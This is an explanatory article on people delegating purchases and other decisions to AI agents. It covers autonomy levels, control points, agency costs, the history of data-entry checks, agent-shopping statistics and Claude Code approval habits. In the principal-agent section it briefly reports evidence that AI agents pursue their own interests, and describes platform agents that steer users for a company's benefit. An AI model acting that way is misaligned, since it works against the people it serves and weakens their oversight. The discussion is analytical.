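# Delegating decisions to AI agents: when people let software negotiate, buy and act for them

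## What does it mean to let an AI agent decide for you?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal. It can browse websites, send messages, fill in forms and make payments. People have long handed some of this work to other people, such as estate agents, brokers and personal assistants. Technology companies now sell software that does parts of it. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. Operator ordered groceries, reserved restaurant tables and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser, much as a person would (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*).

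Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading companies disagree too. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether a model directs its own process and tool use. Users can be confused as well. In a 2026 study that Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

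In an AI agent, a language model breaks the goal into smaller tasks and picks an action. Other software carries out the action, for instance by querying a search engine or logging in to a shop with the user's password, and the model uses the result to pick the next one. Kolt groups the parts around the model into planning, memory (stored information that the agent can look up later) and tool use.

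The person an agent acts for is called its principal, a term from law and economics. A firm can also be a principal. When a shop uses an agent to answer its customers, the shop is the principal and the customer is the counterparty, or the other side of the deal.

### Advice, execution and choice

Delegation means giving an agent the power to make or carry out a decision. Asking for advice is different, because the person still has to act on it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation as more than a division of labour, with authority, responsibility and accountability moving along with the task.

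Suppose a washing machine breaks. "Which quiet machines under £400 get good reviews?" asks for advice. "Order this model from this shop for Friday" asks the agent to carry out a choice the buyer has already made. "Get me a new washing machine" asks the agent to make the choice.

In practice, advice and execution overlap with deciding. Advice narrows the choice, because a buyer who sees three recommended machines will probably not look at the other two hundred. Execution also involves choices. If the shop has no delivery slot on Friday, the agent has to settle for Saturday, switch to a similar model or ask the buyer. Kolt gives a more extreme example, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, which leaves open what to sell, to whom and how. The same problem arises with human agents, and American agency law expects them to interpret the principal's instructions reasonably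 and, in some circumstances, to ask for clarification.

### The control points in a purchase

A control point is a step where a process cannot continue until a person reads, types, chooses or approves something. Replacing a washing machine involves at least eight. The buyer notices the need, searches for machines, makes a shortlist, chooses one, bargains, perhaps over the price or free removal of the old machine, and pays. Someone then has to check that the right machine arrived undamaged, and dispute the charge if it did not.

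Software has been taking over parts of this list for decades. *Agent Applications*, a chart of seven early shopping agents, divides the process into six broader stages. Together, the agents covered every stage from identifying a need to negotiating, but none covered purchase and delivery, or service and evaluation afterwards.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics paper on markets with AI agents, explain the difference between today's tools with the example of an economist reading up on a subject. Google Scholar finds articles, but the economist refines the queries and does the thinking. A chatbot can summarise the papers that the economist uploads. Google's Deep Research agent takes one instruction, then searches, evaluates what it finds, searches again and writes the report, with nobody supervising the steps in between. Applied to the washing machine,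 the division of work looks roughly like this, with "person" marking the steps that a tool leaves alone:

| Control point | Search engine | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a need | Person | Person | Watches a price, a stock level or an end date and raises the alarm |
| Searching | Returns pages for each query | Searches and summarises on request | Keeps searching, changing its queries as results come in |
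| Shortlisting | Ranks links | Suggests models that fit the stated wishes | Discards models that break the buyer's limits |
| Choosing | Person | Recommends | Chooses, if the buyer gave it that power |
| Bargaining | Person | Drafts a message | Exchanges offers with the seller |
| Paying | Person | Person | Fills the basket and pays, often after approval |
| Checking delivery | Person | Person | Tracks the parcel, though a person still has to look at the machine |
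| Disputing | Person | Drafts a complaint | Files the complaint and chases the reply |

The columns describe ways of working more than separate products, since one app can both answer questions and place orders. The last column shows what an agent can do with permission, which is more than most people allow. Sandle (2026) reports in *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* that European consumers are comfortable with AI advice, but most are not ready to give an agent control of their money. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a possible shift from using tools to delegating outcomes. It found that agents with authority to act for consumers were still rare in early 2026.

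Companies have been most careful to keep users in control of payment. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent buy things for its user. The user first sees the seller, the items, the total and the card, and then confirms, for example with a fingerprint or a face scan, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has added a checkout option in which the agent prepares the purchase and the buyer approves it, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

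Such a screen lets a buyer see that the total is too high or the seller is unfamiliar, but the buyer can't tell from the seller, items and price whether a better machine was on sale elsewhere. Someone who leaves the searching and shortlisting to an agent has therefore delegated much of the choice, even if the agent needs their approval before paying.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much a person delegates to an AI agent depends partly on how the developer built it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capability and the range of tools it can use. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. An agent that runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy,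 even if it can only call a calculator.

Their scale has five levels, and each takes its name from the role of the user.

At level 1 the user is an operator, so the buyer plans the purchase, visits the shops' websites and compares the machines. The agent helps when asked, for example by summarising reviews. It may suggest a step, but it waits for approval before taking it.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. Buyer and agent share a plan that both can edit, and they work in parallel. For example, the buyer measures the gap under the worktop while the agent collects prices. The buyer can take over the agent's work at any time. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at this level.

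At level 3, the agent leads and the user acts as a consultant. The agent asks the buyer whether a quiet spin matters more than a low electricity bill, then uses the answer to continue. The buyer can pause the work and request changes, but may not be able to take direct control.

A level 4 agent needs only an approver. It returns to the user when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step such as payment. A level 3 agent would ask what kind of machine the buyer has in mind, while a level 4 agent picks one, asks the buyer to approve it and offers alternatives only if the buyer says no. The ChatGPT Wallet confirmation fits level 4.

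At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent buys the washing machine on its own, and the buyer can only read a log of its activity or press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for sealed-off test environments and for tasks so complex that a user who stepped in would make the result worse.

Levels 4 and 5 can be closer than they look. A disengaged user approves actions without reading them, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4. They also doubt that an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If a user's careless approval is the only safeguard against a harmful action, the risk is close to that of an agent that never asks.

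Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which borrows the five levels to sort companies' agents by risk, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and compares them with the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Measuring an agent's level is harder than naming it. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding help step by step, first approvals, then advice and so on, until it passes a set threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This doesn't quite fit their own definition, because an agent that could finish alone, but whose developer makes it ask first, would be rated level 5 if the testers looked only at how much help it needed. They would also have to record how much help it asks for.

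A single purchase can also mix levels, since an agent may search without asking anything but stop at the checkout. For shopping, it makes more sense to give a level to each control point than to the agent as a whole.

### Ink, broadband and a flat

Some decisions are more sensible to delegate than others. Reordering printer ink, renewing a broadband contract and renting a flat are ordinary examples that cover much of the range. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation. Four are especially useful here: criticality (how bad a failure would be), reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of taste). Shahidi and colleagues add the dimensionality of preferences (how many separate things the person cares about).

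Buying printer ink is an easy decision to delegate because only the price of a cartridge is at stake. The buyer has just a few criteria: the cartridge should fit the printer, cost little, arrive before the old one runs out, and perhaps come from the printer's maker. Anyone can check the result by printing a page, and an unopened cartridge can usually be returned.

A broadband contract ties the household to a provider for perhaps a year or two, so a bad choice can cost hundreds of pounds. The customer weighs the monthly price against speed, reliability, contract length, price rises during the contract and the chance of a few days offline during a switch. There may be room to bargain with the current provider. The customer can reverse the decision, but leaving early often means paying a fee, and some faults only show up after weeks of use. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* describes an imaginary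 service whose agent looks for better deals on broadband, utilities and insurance, switches provider once the customer has approved, and alerts the customer before any high-impact or irreversible step. The CMA lists a switch that does not reflect the customer's preferences among the risks.

Renting a flat is a hard decision to delegate. Rent is many households' largest bill, and undoing the choice means moving again. The tenant cares about the commute, noise, light, safety, layout, landlord and many other things, some of which only come to mind at the viewing. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in buying a house. A seller mostly trades price against speed, while a buyer weighs location, schools, size, style and resale value, so most people find it easier to decide whom to sell to than what to buy. When so many preferences matter, small errors in describing them can lead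 to large errors in the result. Some steps in the search are also irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues include sending an external email among these, and an agent that mentions the tenant's top budget in its first message to a landlord does lasting harm to the tenant's bargaining position before anyone has seen the flat.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the trouble that comes with acting through somebody else the principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to them. They reasoned that if both look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. Agency costs are the sum of the principal's effort on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees,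 and the loss that usually remains because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal. With an AI agent, this difference can arise in two ways. The agent may act on an incomplete or mistaken account of what its principal wants, either because the person could not put it fully into words or because the model misinterpreted the words; Shahidi and colleagues treat these as separate failures. Or someone may have built the agent to serve another party. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but he points out that for-profit companies develop the most advanced ones, and that these are not loyal to their users by default. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) considers a shop's assistant that declines to give information about a competitor's product. If the law treated that assistant as an agent, it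 would be the agent of the company that deployed it, however helpful the customer found it. A platform agent is controlled by a company that earns money from steering its users or from their data, while an agent advocate serves only its user and is under that user's control.

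## What does the automation of data entry show about removing people from a process?

An agent that chooses and pays for a washing machine removes the person it acts for from steps that used to need a person. Something similar happened earlier with data entry, the work of copying information from paper into a machine. Until the 1950s, a computer could not use a form until somebody had read it and typed it out, so a person had a chance to check every form. Governments and companies removed most of those typists over the following decades, while researchers measured the errors and statisticians counted the jobs. The comparison is useful even though AI agents did not develop out of data entry, because the typists also did work besides typing, and their employers had to find other ways to get it done.

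### From punched cards to direct connections

Large-scale data entry began with the 1890 US census, for which Herman Hollerith stored each person's details as holes in a card. At first, clerks punched the holes by hand, much as a conductor punches a ticket, according to Columbia University's *IBM Key Punches*. By 1949, when IBM introduced its 026 card punch, an operator typed on a keyboard and the machine cut the holes. An expert could finish 200 cards an hour, according to Columbia University's *The IBM 026 Key Punch*.

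Banks and the military, where a wrong digit could cause serious problems, employed a second typist to check the first. The second typist retyped the same form on a verifier, a machine that looked like the card punch. The verifier compared each keystroke with the holes already in the card and cut a notch above any column that didn't match, so the second typist did not have to notice the mistake. An error got through only if both typists made it, for instance by misreading the same untidy 7.

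In 1954, US Census Bureau engineers and the National Bureau of Standards completed FOSDIC, a device that read pencil-filled circles from microfilm and turned them into computer code. With FOSDIC, clerks no longer had to punch answers onto cards for the 1960 census, according to the Census Bureau's *About the 1960 Decennial Census*. But census takers that year still had to copy the answers from questionnaires to a second form that the machine could read, according to the bureau's *FOSDIC*. From 1970, the machine could read every questionnaire directly because the bureau had changed the form to suit it.

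*Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found optical character recognition mainly at firms that printed bills or other forms, sent them out and got them back, such as electricity and credit card companies. The machines were expensive, and most could read only a few typefaces. One workplace had moved 90% of its data entry to optical readers, but its staff of card punchers had shrunk by only 20%.

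Later inventions removed typing at other points. In June 1974 a supermarket in Ohio sold a packet of chewing gum by scanning its barcode, so the cashier did not have to key in the price. In 1979 an American committee began work on standards for electronic data interchange, which let one firm's computer send an order to another's in an agreed format. Before that, a clerk at the supplier often retyped an order that the buyer's computer had printed. Browser autofill, which Microsoft added to Internet Explorer for web forms in 1999, saved customers from typing their own addresses. An application programming interface (API) connects programs directly, so nobody has to fill in a form. After eBay opened one to outside developers in 2000, a seller's stock software could list items without anyone visiting the website.

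### The jobs that went and the typing that moved

Critchlow and colleagues expected the number of American keypunch operators to fall from 300,000 in 1970 to 235,000 in 1980, but the fall came later. Official counts for 1980 were above the forecast, at 271,000 in a household survey and about 382,000 in the census. One likely reason is that offices found more data to enter. A workplace in the 1974 study had installed an optical reader, kept all its card punchers and processed more data.

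The steep decline shows up in the figures after 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which comes from a survey of households, has 514,000 full-time data entry keyers in 2000 and 180,000 in 2025, a drop of 65%. The bureau also surveys employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the editions for May 2007, May 2011 and May 2023 show a similar trend:

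| Year | Full-time data entry keyers, household survey | Data entry keyers, employer survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 435,000 | 376,970 |
| 2007 | 381,000 | 286,540 |
| 2011 | 280,000 | 211,200 |
| 2023 | 185,000 | 154,230 |

The surveys count differently, so it is better to read down each column than to compare across them. In 2025, 65 years after the census first read its forms by machine, the United States still had 131,800 data entry workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* table. The bureau projects 98,200 for 2035, and in its *Employment Projections* (2026) release it expects automation tools, including AI, to reduce demand for several kinds of office work.

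Typing also fell by less than the job figures did, because some of it moved to other people. Critchlow and colleagues describe airline ticket agents who began entering sales at a terminal in their own office, which left less work for the card punchers at the computer centre. One computer manufacturer told them that people outside computing would soon do 90% of all terminal work. Customers now do much of this typing on the web, where they enter their own names, dates and card numbers when they book a flight.

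Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, point out that answers typed straight into a web form are very hard to verify because they aren't recorded anywhere else. A customer knows their own travel dates better than a clerk does, but if they type the 12th instead of the 21st, there is no paper form to check the entry against.

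### What the typist did besides typing

Anyone who copies a form also reads it, at least a little. A typist who sees an electricity bill of £90,000 for a one-bedroom flat can set the form aside and ask a supervisor. Paper also moves slowly, so if a form waits in a tray until the next morning, the customer has time to ring up and correct it.

Questioning absurd entries wasn't quite part of the typist's job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines data entry keyers as people who operate a data entry device and may also verify data and prepare material for printing, but the definition doesn't mention asking questions. No official figures show how often typists caught absurd entries, and it would be easy to overestimate how often they did, since an operator processing 200 cards an hour had 18 seconds for each.

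A mistake at Citigroup shows how these informal checks can fail and how a different one can work. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025) reported that the payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem in the bank's accounts 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. According to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, Citigroup said such a large payment would not have gone through anyway.

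The second official at Citigroup had a weaker way to catch errors than the typist at the verifier. If the official had retyped the amount from the original instruction, the two figures would not have matched. Approving a number by looking at it depends on attention, which also fades when people approve an agent's actions one after another.

Offices now use three main substitutes for an attentive typist. One is validation rules, which check whether each entry is possible or plausible. IPUMS, a project that turns old census records into research data, ran its typed records through a program that flagged, for example, a two-year-old boy recorded as divorced. The program corrected some simple errors itself and listed the harder cases for staff to examine one by one, according to IPUMS's *Data Consistency Checking*. Such a rule catches only the errors that somebody anticipated. It would stop a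 bill of £90,000 but let through £84 typed in place of £48.

The second substitute is an exception queue, a list of the harder cases that software passes to a person while it handles the ordinary entries. In a Brazilian health survey, *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, scanning software highlighted any answer it could not recognise so that someone could settle it by hand. The queue replaces the typist's walk to a supervisor with an unreadable answer, but it depends on the software detecting its own failures. If the software reads a badly written 7 as a 1 and doesn't flag it, nobody checks the answer.

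Reconciliation, the comparison of two records that should agree, can catch such errors. The Brazilian team had health workers type in the same questionnaires that the software scanned, and checked the paper forms whenever the two versions differed. In the first comparison, with a tenth of the sample complete, 2.67% of answers did not match.

A looser form of reconciliation checks totals instead of single entries. In the 1960 census, the computer filled in a missing age by copying it from the last person it had processed with the same characteristics, such as marital status. Nobody could review every one of these guesses, so, according to census documentation published by Social Explorer, the Census Bureau limited how many the computer could make in each area. If an area exceeded the limit, staff rejected its data and went back to the original forms to find the cause.

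### How often people and machines get it wrong

The best error figures come from medical research, where a wrong number can change the result of a trial. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Single entry, with one typist, had 29 errors per 10,000 fields. Double entry, with two typists and a third person to resolve their disagreements, had 14. Optical scanning had 74.

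Few of these papers compared methods on the same material, so some of the difference may come from the forms and the staff. Error rates for scanning ranged from 2 to 358 per 10,000 fields. Garza and colleagues also suspect that research teams with low error rates were more willing to publish them.

Paulsen and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, putting 398 questionnaires from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients through all three methods. On 21,608 tick-box fields, the single typist made eight errors, while double entry and the scanner each made one. On 297 fields of handwritten digits, the single typist made two errors, double entry one and the scanner three, which is too few to rank the methods.

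The scanner, however, stopped and waited for a person whenever it could not interpret an answer. This happened for 0.25% of the answers on one tick-box questionnaire and for 20.2% of the handwritten scores. Its accuracy therefore depended on both the machine and the person, and the amount of human work depended on how tidy the form was.

### From entering data to making choices

Data entry software copies what somebody has already decided. Other kinds of automation act on a rule a person sets beforehand. They require standing permission, which is approval given once, within stated limits, for a class of later actions. Automatic bill payment, online auctions, share trading and advertising all worked this way before AI agents existed.

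Automatic bill payment software decides very little. British companies began to collect direct debits in the 1960s, and American banks opened their first automated clearing house, a network for electronic payments between accounts, in 1972. The customer chooses which company may collect and from which account. The company sets the amount and the date, and the bank's computer pays unless the account is short of money or the customer has cancelled. Customers used to have to open a bill to pay it, and might notice that it had doubled and ring up to ask why. The company may still send a notice of the amount, but the bank's computer can now pay without anyone reading it.

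eBay's proxy bidding, which dates from the company's early years in the 1990s, gives the software a little more to do. A bidder enters the most they would pay for, say, a used camera. The software then bids on their behalf, always by the smallest amount needed to stay in front. If one person enters £50, the next highest bidder enters £35 and bids rise in steps of £1, the first person wins at £36. In general, the winner pays whichever is lower: their own maximum, or the second-highest maximum plus one step.

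Under this rule, a bidder who knows what the camera is worth to them has little reason to enter any other amount. With a lower maximum, they risk losing the camera at a price they would have paid, and with a higher one, they risk paying more than it's worth to them. The price they pay depends mostly on the other bidders. eBay's commission grows with the sale price, so its interests differ from the bidder's, but the rule is simple enough for a bidder to check against the bidding history. The software can't alert the bidder that another seller has the same camera for £30, and it doesn't check whether they still want one.

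In algorithmic share trading, an investor decides what to buy or sell and how much, and may set a price limit and a deadline. The program splits the order into small pieces and decides when to send each one, so that a large sale does not push the price down all at once. Some firms also let programs decide what to trade. In January 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that estimates typically put high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, at half or more of US share volume.

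A few months later, on 6 May 2010, an American fund manager used one such program to sell about $4.1 billion of share-index futures (75,000 contracts whose value follows the stock market). According to the two US regulators that investigated, the manager set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Other traders' programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the manager's program sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes. Share prices plunged and then mostly recovered.

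The exchange disputed the claim that this order set off the crash. Either way, the program followed its instructions. A human trader with the same order might have phoned the client when prices began to collapse, just as a typist might have queried a strange bill. Exchanges have since introduced automatic pauses in trading when a share's price moves too far too quickly. These pauses combine a validation rule with a deliberate delay.

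Advertising auctions happen too often and too fast for any person to take part directly. When someone searches for "quiet washing machine", Google runs an auction for the advertising space beside the results. A shop that uses automated bidding sets a budget and a target, such as £20 of advertising per sale. The software estimates how likely each click is to lead to a sale and bids accordingly. If it estimates a 2% chance, the click is worth 2% of £20, or 40p.

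The shop can see whether it met the £20 target, but it can't easily see whether the advertisements caused the sales. eBay tested this in 2012 when it stopped paying for advertisements on searches that included its name. The economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found that almost all the visitors who would have clicked those advertisements still came through the unpaid links. An advertiser could meet its target on such searches for years while paying for customers who would have come anyway. The company that sells the advertising space often supplies the bidding software too, which makes the software a platform agent, and that company has little reason to point this out.

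### What to check a choice against

A typed figure is right if it matches the source document. According to Garza and colleagues, calling an entry wrong requires comparing it with a reference accepted as correct, known as a gold standard. Without one, a checker can count only disagreements between records, and two records can agree and both be wrong. Paulsen and colleagues had the paper forms but checked them only where the three methods differed, so they would have missed an error common to all three.

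For a choice, the closest equivalent to a source document is what the person wanted, and only part of that can be written down. If the buyer says that the washing machine must cost less than £400, be no wider than 60 centimetres and arrive by Friday, ordinary validation rules can check all three requirements. They can't check whether the buyer would have paid £30 more for a quieter model if the buyer never mentioned it and perhaps never thought about it. A wrong digit may surface later when the accounts don't balance, but a mediocre choice of washing machine can go unnoticed because the machine works and the buyer never sees the better one.

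Data entry becomes less reliable as it requires more judgement and less copying. Garza and colleagues studied a fourth method, medical record abstraction, in which someone reads a patient's file and extracts the facts a study needs. It had 657 errors per 10,000 fields, about 23 times the rate for a single typist. The studies differ too much for that ratio to be exact, but the task is plainly harder. The reader has to find the relevant note and decide what it means, and an agent has to do something similar when asked for "a decent quiet machine".

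Older forms of automated choice avoided much of this difficulty because they needed very little input. An eBay bidder supplies one number, and an advertiser supplies a budget and a target. Somebody had already reduced the decision to a machine-readable form, as the Census Bureau did with its pencil circles. This is easy to do for buying printer ink but very hard for choosing a flat.

Some of the checks from data entry could carry over to AI agents. An agent could put doubtful cases in an exception queue and ask the buyer about them. A buyer could also imitate double entry by making a few choices without seeing the agent's picks, then comparing the two. If they differ, the agent may have misunderstood, or it may have found something better that the buyer overlooked. The buyer's choices are also a less stable reference than a paper source document, because they might change from one day to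 the next.

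## How much control have people handed over so far?

Most shoppers still choose and pay for products themselves. More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). Programmers have handed over much more control. Many let an agent take ten or more actions in a row, such as editing files and running commands, before they look at the result.

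### What the sales records count

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) separates three meanings of "AI shopping". Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops, and BFCM stands for Black Friday and Cyber Monday. AI-referred traffic consists of people who click through to a shop from an AI assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. Agentic orders are those an agent placed itself. A buyer who asks a chatbot about quiet washing machines and then places the order themselves could be counted in the first two categories, but only the third measures how often people let an agent complete the purchase.

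The payment company Stripe has one of the clearer records because its digital wallet, Link, connects AI assistants to their users' money. Landymore (2026), citing the New York Times, reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday this year. Over the same period in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments, or $2,000 for every dollar that agents spent this year. Forter puts the average agent order at $218, against $98 for direct purchases, so one dollar in 2,000 is roughly one order in 4,400. This estimate is crude because it combines data from two companies and two different years, but it is fairly close to Manic's figure. Stripe earns money from payments and would presumably have preferred a larger number, which makes this one more credible.

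Forter reported that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network from 26 to 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. That multiple shows little about agents' share of all orders, because a rise from one order in 1.2 million to one in about 6,100 would also be 197-fold. Much of the growth is very recent. Meta introduced Muse, a personal AI agent, in September 2026, and in the last full week of November it placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter detected. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, described agent shopping as a three-month-old technology and said that the people who use it seem to be coming back.

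Security companies also publish large numbers, and they sell tools that distinguish customers' agents from criminals' bots. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Cheq, recorded a 100-fold increase in agent traffic. Traffic is a poor guide to purchases, since an agent that compares prices may visit twenty shops and buy from one or none. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that more than 65% of Arkose Labs' customers had encountered AI agents at logins, registrations or checkouts between July and September. Those customers are businesses, and the figure doesn't show how many agents each one encountered.

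Consultancies that advise retailers have a similar interest in the subject. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), a Fortune article, cites a Kearney report that Amazon's AI assistant supported $12 billion of extra sales last year, about 2% of the company's business. "Supported" is a loose word, because a shopper who asked the assistant one question may have bought the item anyway. The same article reports that AI-referred traffic to American retail sites rose 393% in a year, according to the research firm Emarketer, but that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to Bain, which used data from Similarweb. Both figures can be right, because AI-referred traffic started from almost nothing.

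### What people say they would do

According to survey figures in a photo caption from Wahba's article, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

The 23% comes from a survey of 2,065 American consumers that the Harris Poll ran for Visa, reported in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026). It counts people who said they would trust the technology with a payment, whether or not they had tried it. Trust rose to 61% when the question named Visa as the company managing the agent's payment. Visa is building systems for such payments, so it benefits from a finding that people distrust AI in general but trust Visa. The jump also shows how much the answer depends on the wording, since "generative AI" makes people think of a chatbot that makes things up and "Visa" makes them think of a card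 they have used for years.

The source of the 54% is harder to identify because the caption doesn't name a pollster. Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season’s Secret Santa?* (2026) reports a 54% from a separate survey of more than 1,000 American adults, which Morning Consult ran for Visa in the autumn, but that figure is the share who were comfortable with AI suggesting gift ideas. People can be comfortable with that without ever having done it, so the caption's 54% may not measure use. In the same survey, 65% said they would let AI assist with their holiday shopping, and 41% said they wouldn't tell the recipient that AI had helped choose the gift.

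Other surveys seem to disagree about even the simplest kind of use. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping. Less than two weeks later, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cited a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of American shoppers planned to use it that weekend. Part of the gap probably comes from whom the pollsters asked, since people who shop on Black Friday are keener shoppers than Americans in general. Respondents may also have understood "use AI" differently, and some may not have counted the AI summary at the top of a search page.

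People give surprisingly positive answers to questions about agents when nothing is at stake. In April 2026, 48% of consumers were at least somewhat interested in having an agent shop for groceries or plan meals, and 44% in having one buy gifts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Shopping Agents Put New Pressure on Payments Companies* (2026). PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, produced the research with Paymentology, a payments firm. "At least somewhat interested" can include people who would only like to see a demonstration as well as people who would hand over a card number.

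### Why the surveys and the records disagree

Surveys usually count people, while sales records count orders. Imagine 100 shoppers who place ten orders each. Sixty of them ask a chatbot for advice about at least one purchase, and one of the sixty lets an agent place a single order. A survey would find that 60% of shoppers used AI, while the shops' records would show that agents placed one order in 1,000. Both figures would be correct, and the gap between them would not be evidence that anyone had answered the survey dishonestly.

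The two kinds of evidence also cover different steps at which people can hand over control. In the Morning Consult survey, people were most comfortable with AI comparing prices (61%), checking availability (59%) and finding discounts (57%). These tasks all come before the choice, and the buyer can ignore the results. In Visa's other survey, a much smaller share of people were willing to delegate payment, which commits money.

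Some people may try delegating and be disappointed. Earlier in the autumn, Visa had 22 personal agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper's needs, Wahba reports. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask useful questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Other people had little chance to delegate, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet only two weeks before Black Friday and some retailers block agents altogether. Some people also enjoy shopping, as Landymore points out.

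Retailers can see AI agents visit but cannot connect the visits to sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026). If an agent recommends a washing machine on Monday and the buyer orders it on Thursday, the order looks like any other. Orders that agents place themselves can also be hard to spot. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday went through a shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the same forms as a person, and Arkose found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions gave no verified identity. Some agent orders therefore probably pass as human ones. But even if the true number were ten times Manic's, people would still place more than 600 orders for each one placed by an agent.

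### From approving steps to approving plans

Programmers also began by approving each thing the agent did. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and it can ask before acting. Asking every time suits a short task. When a task takes dozens of actions, the repeated prompts become a nuisance and users sometimes stop paying attention to them, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*.

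Anthropic responded with Plan Mode, in which Claude Code first shows the user everything it intends to do. The user can edit the plan before approving it as a whole, and can still interrupt once the work has started. Anthropic says that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

If an agent is buying a washing machine, approving each step would mean agreeing to let it open one shop's website, then read a review, then open the next shop's website. A plan might be to compare four named shops, rule out anything over £400 or wider than 60 centimetres, and order the quietest machine left. The buyer could notice that the plan leaves out running costs, which no single step would have revealed. But the plan doesn't show whether the agent will count a £25 delivery charge towards the £400. When something happens that the plan doesn't cover, the agent has to decide for itself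 or ask the buyer.

With standing permission, an agent can take a whole class of actions without asking each time. In Anthropic's chat and desktop apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Someone might always allow the agent to read their calendar but insist on approving every invitation it sends. Limits on amounts also suit office work. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip, a rule could make it flag anything over $100. On the scale of five levels of autonomy, "always allow" moves an action from level 4, where the user approves it, to level 5, where the user can at most watch.

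People let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one instruction and the work that follows it.) They seem to supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong, whereas new users check each action beforehand and so have less reason to interrupt.

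A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction in sessions where it also made most of the planning decisions, compared with about eight where users made most of the execution decisions.

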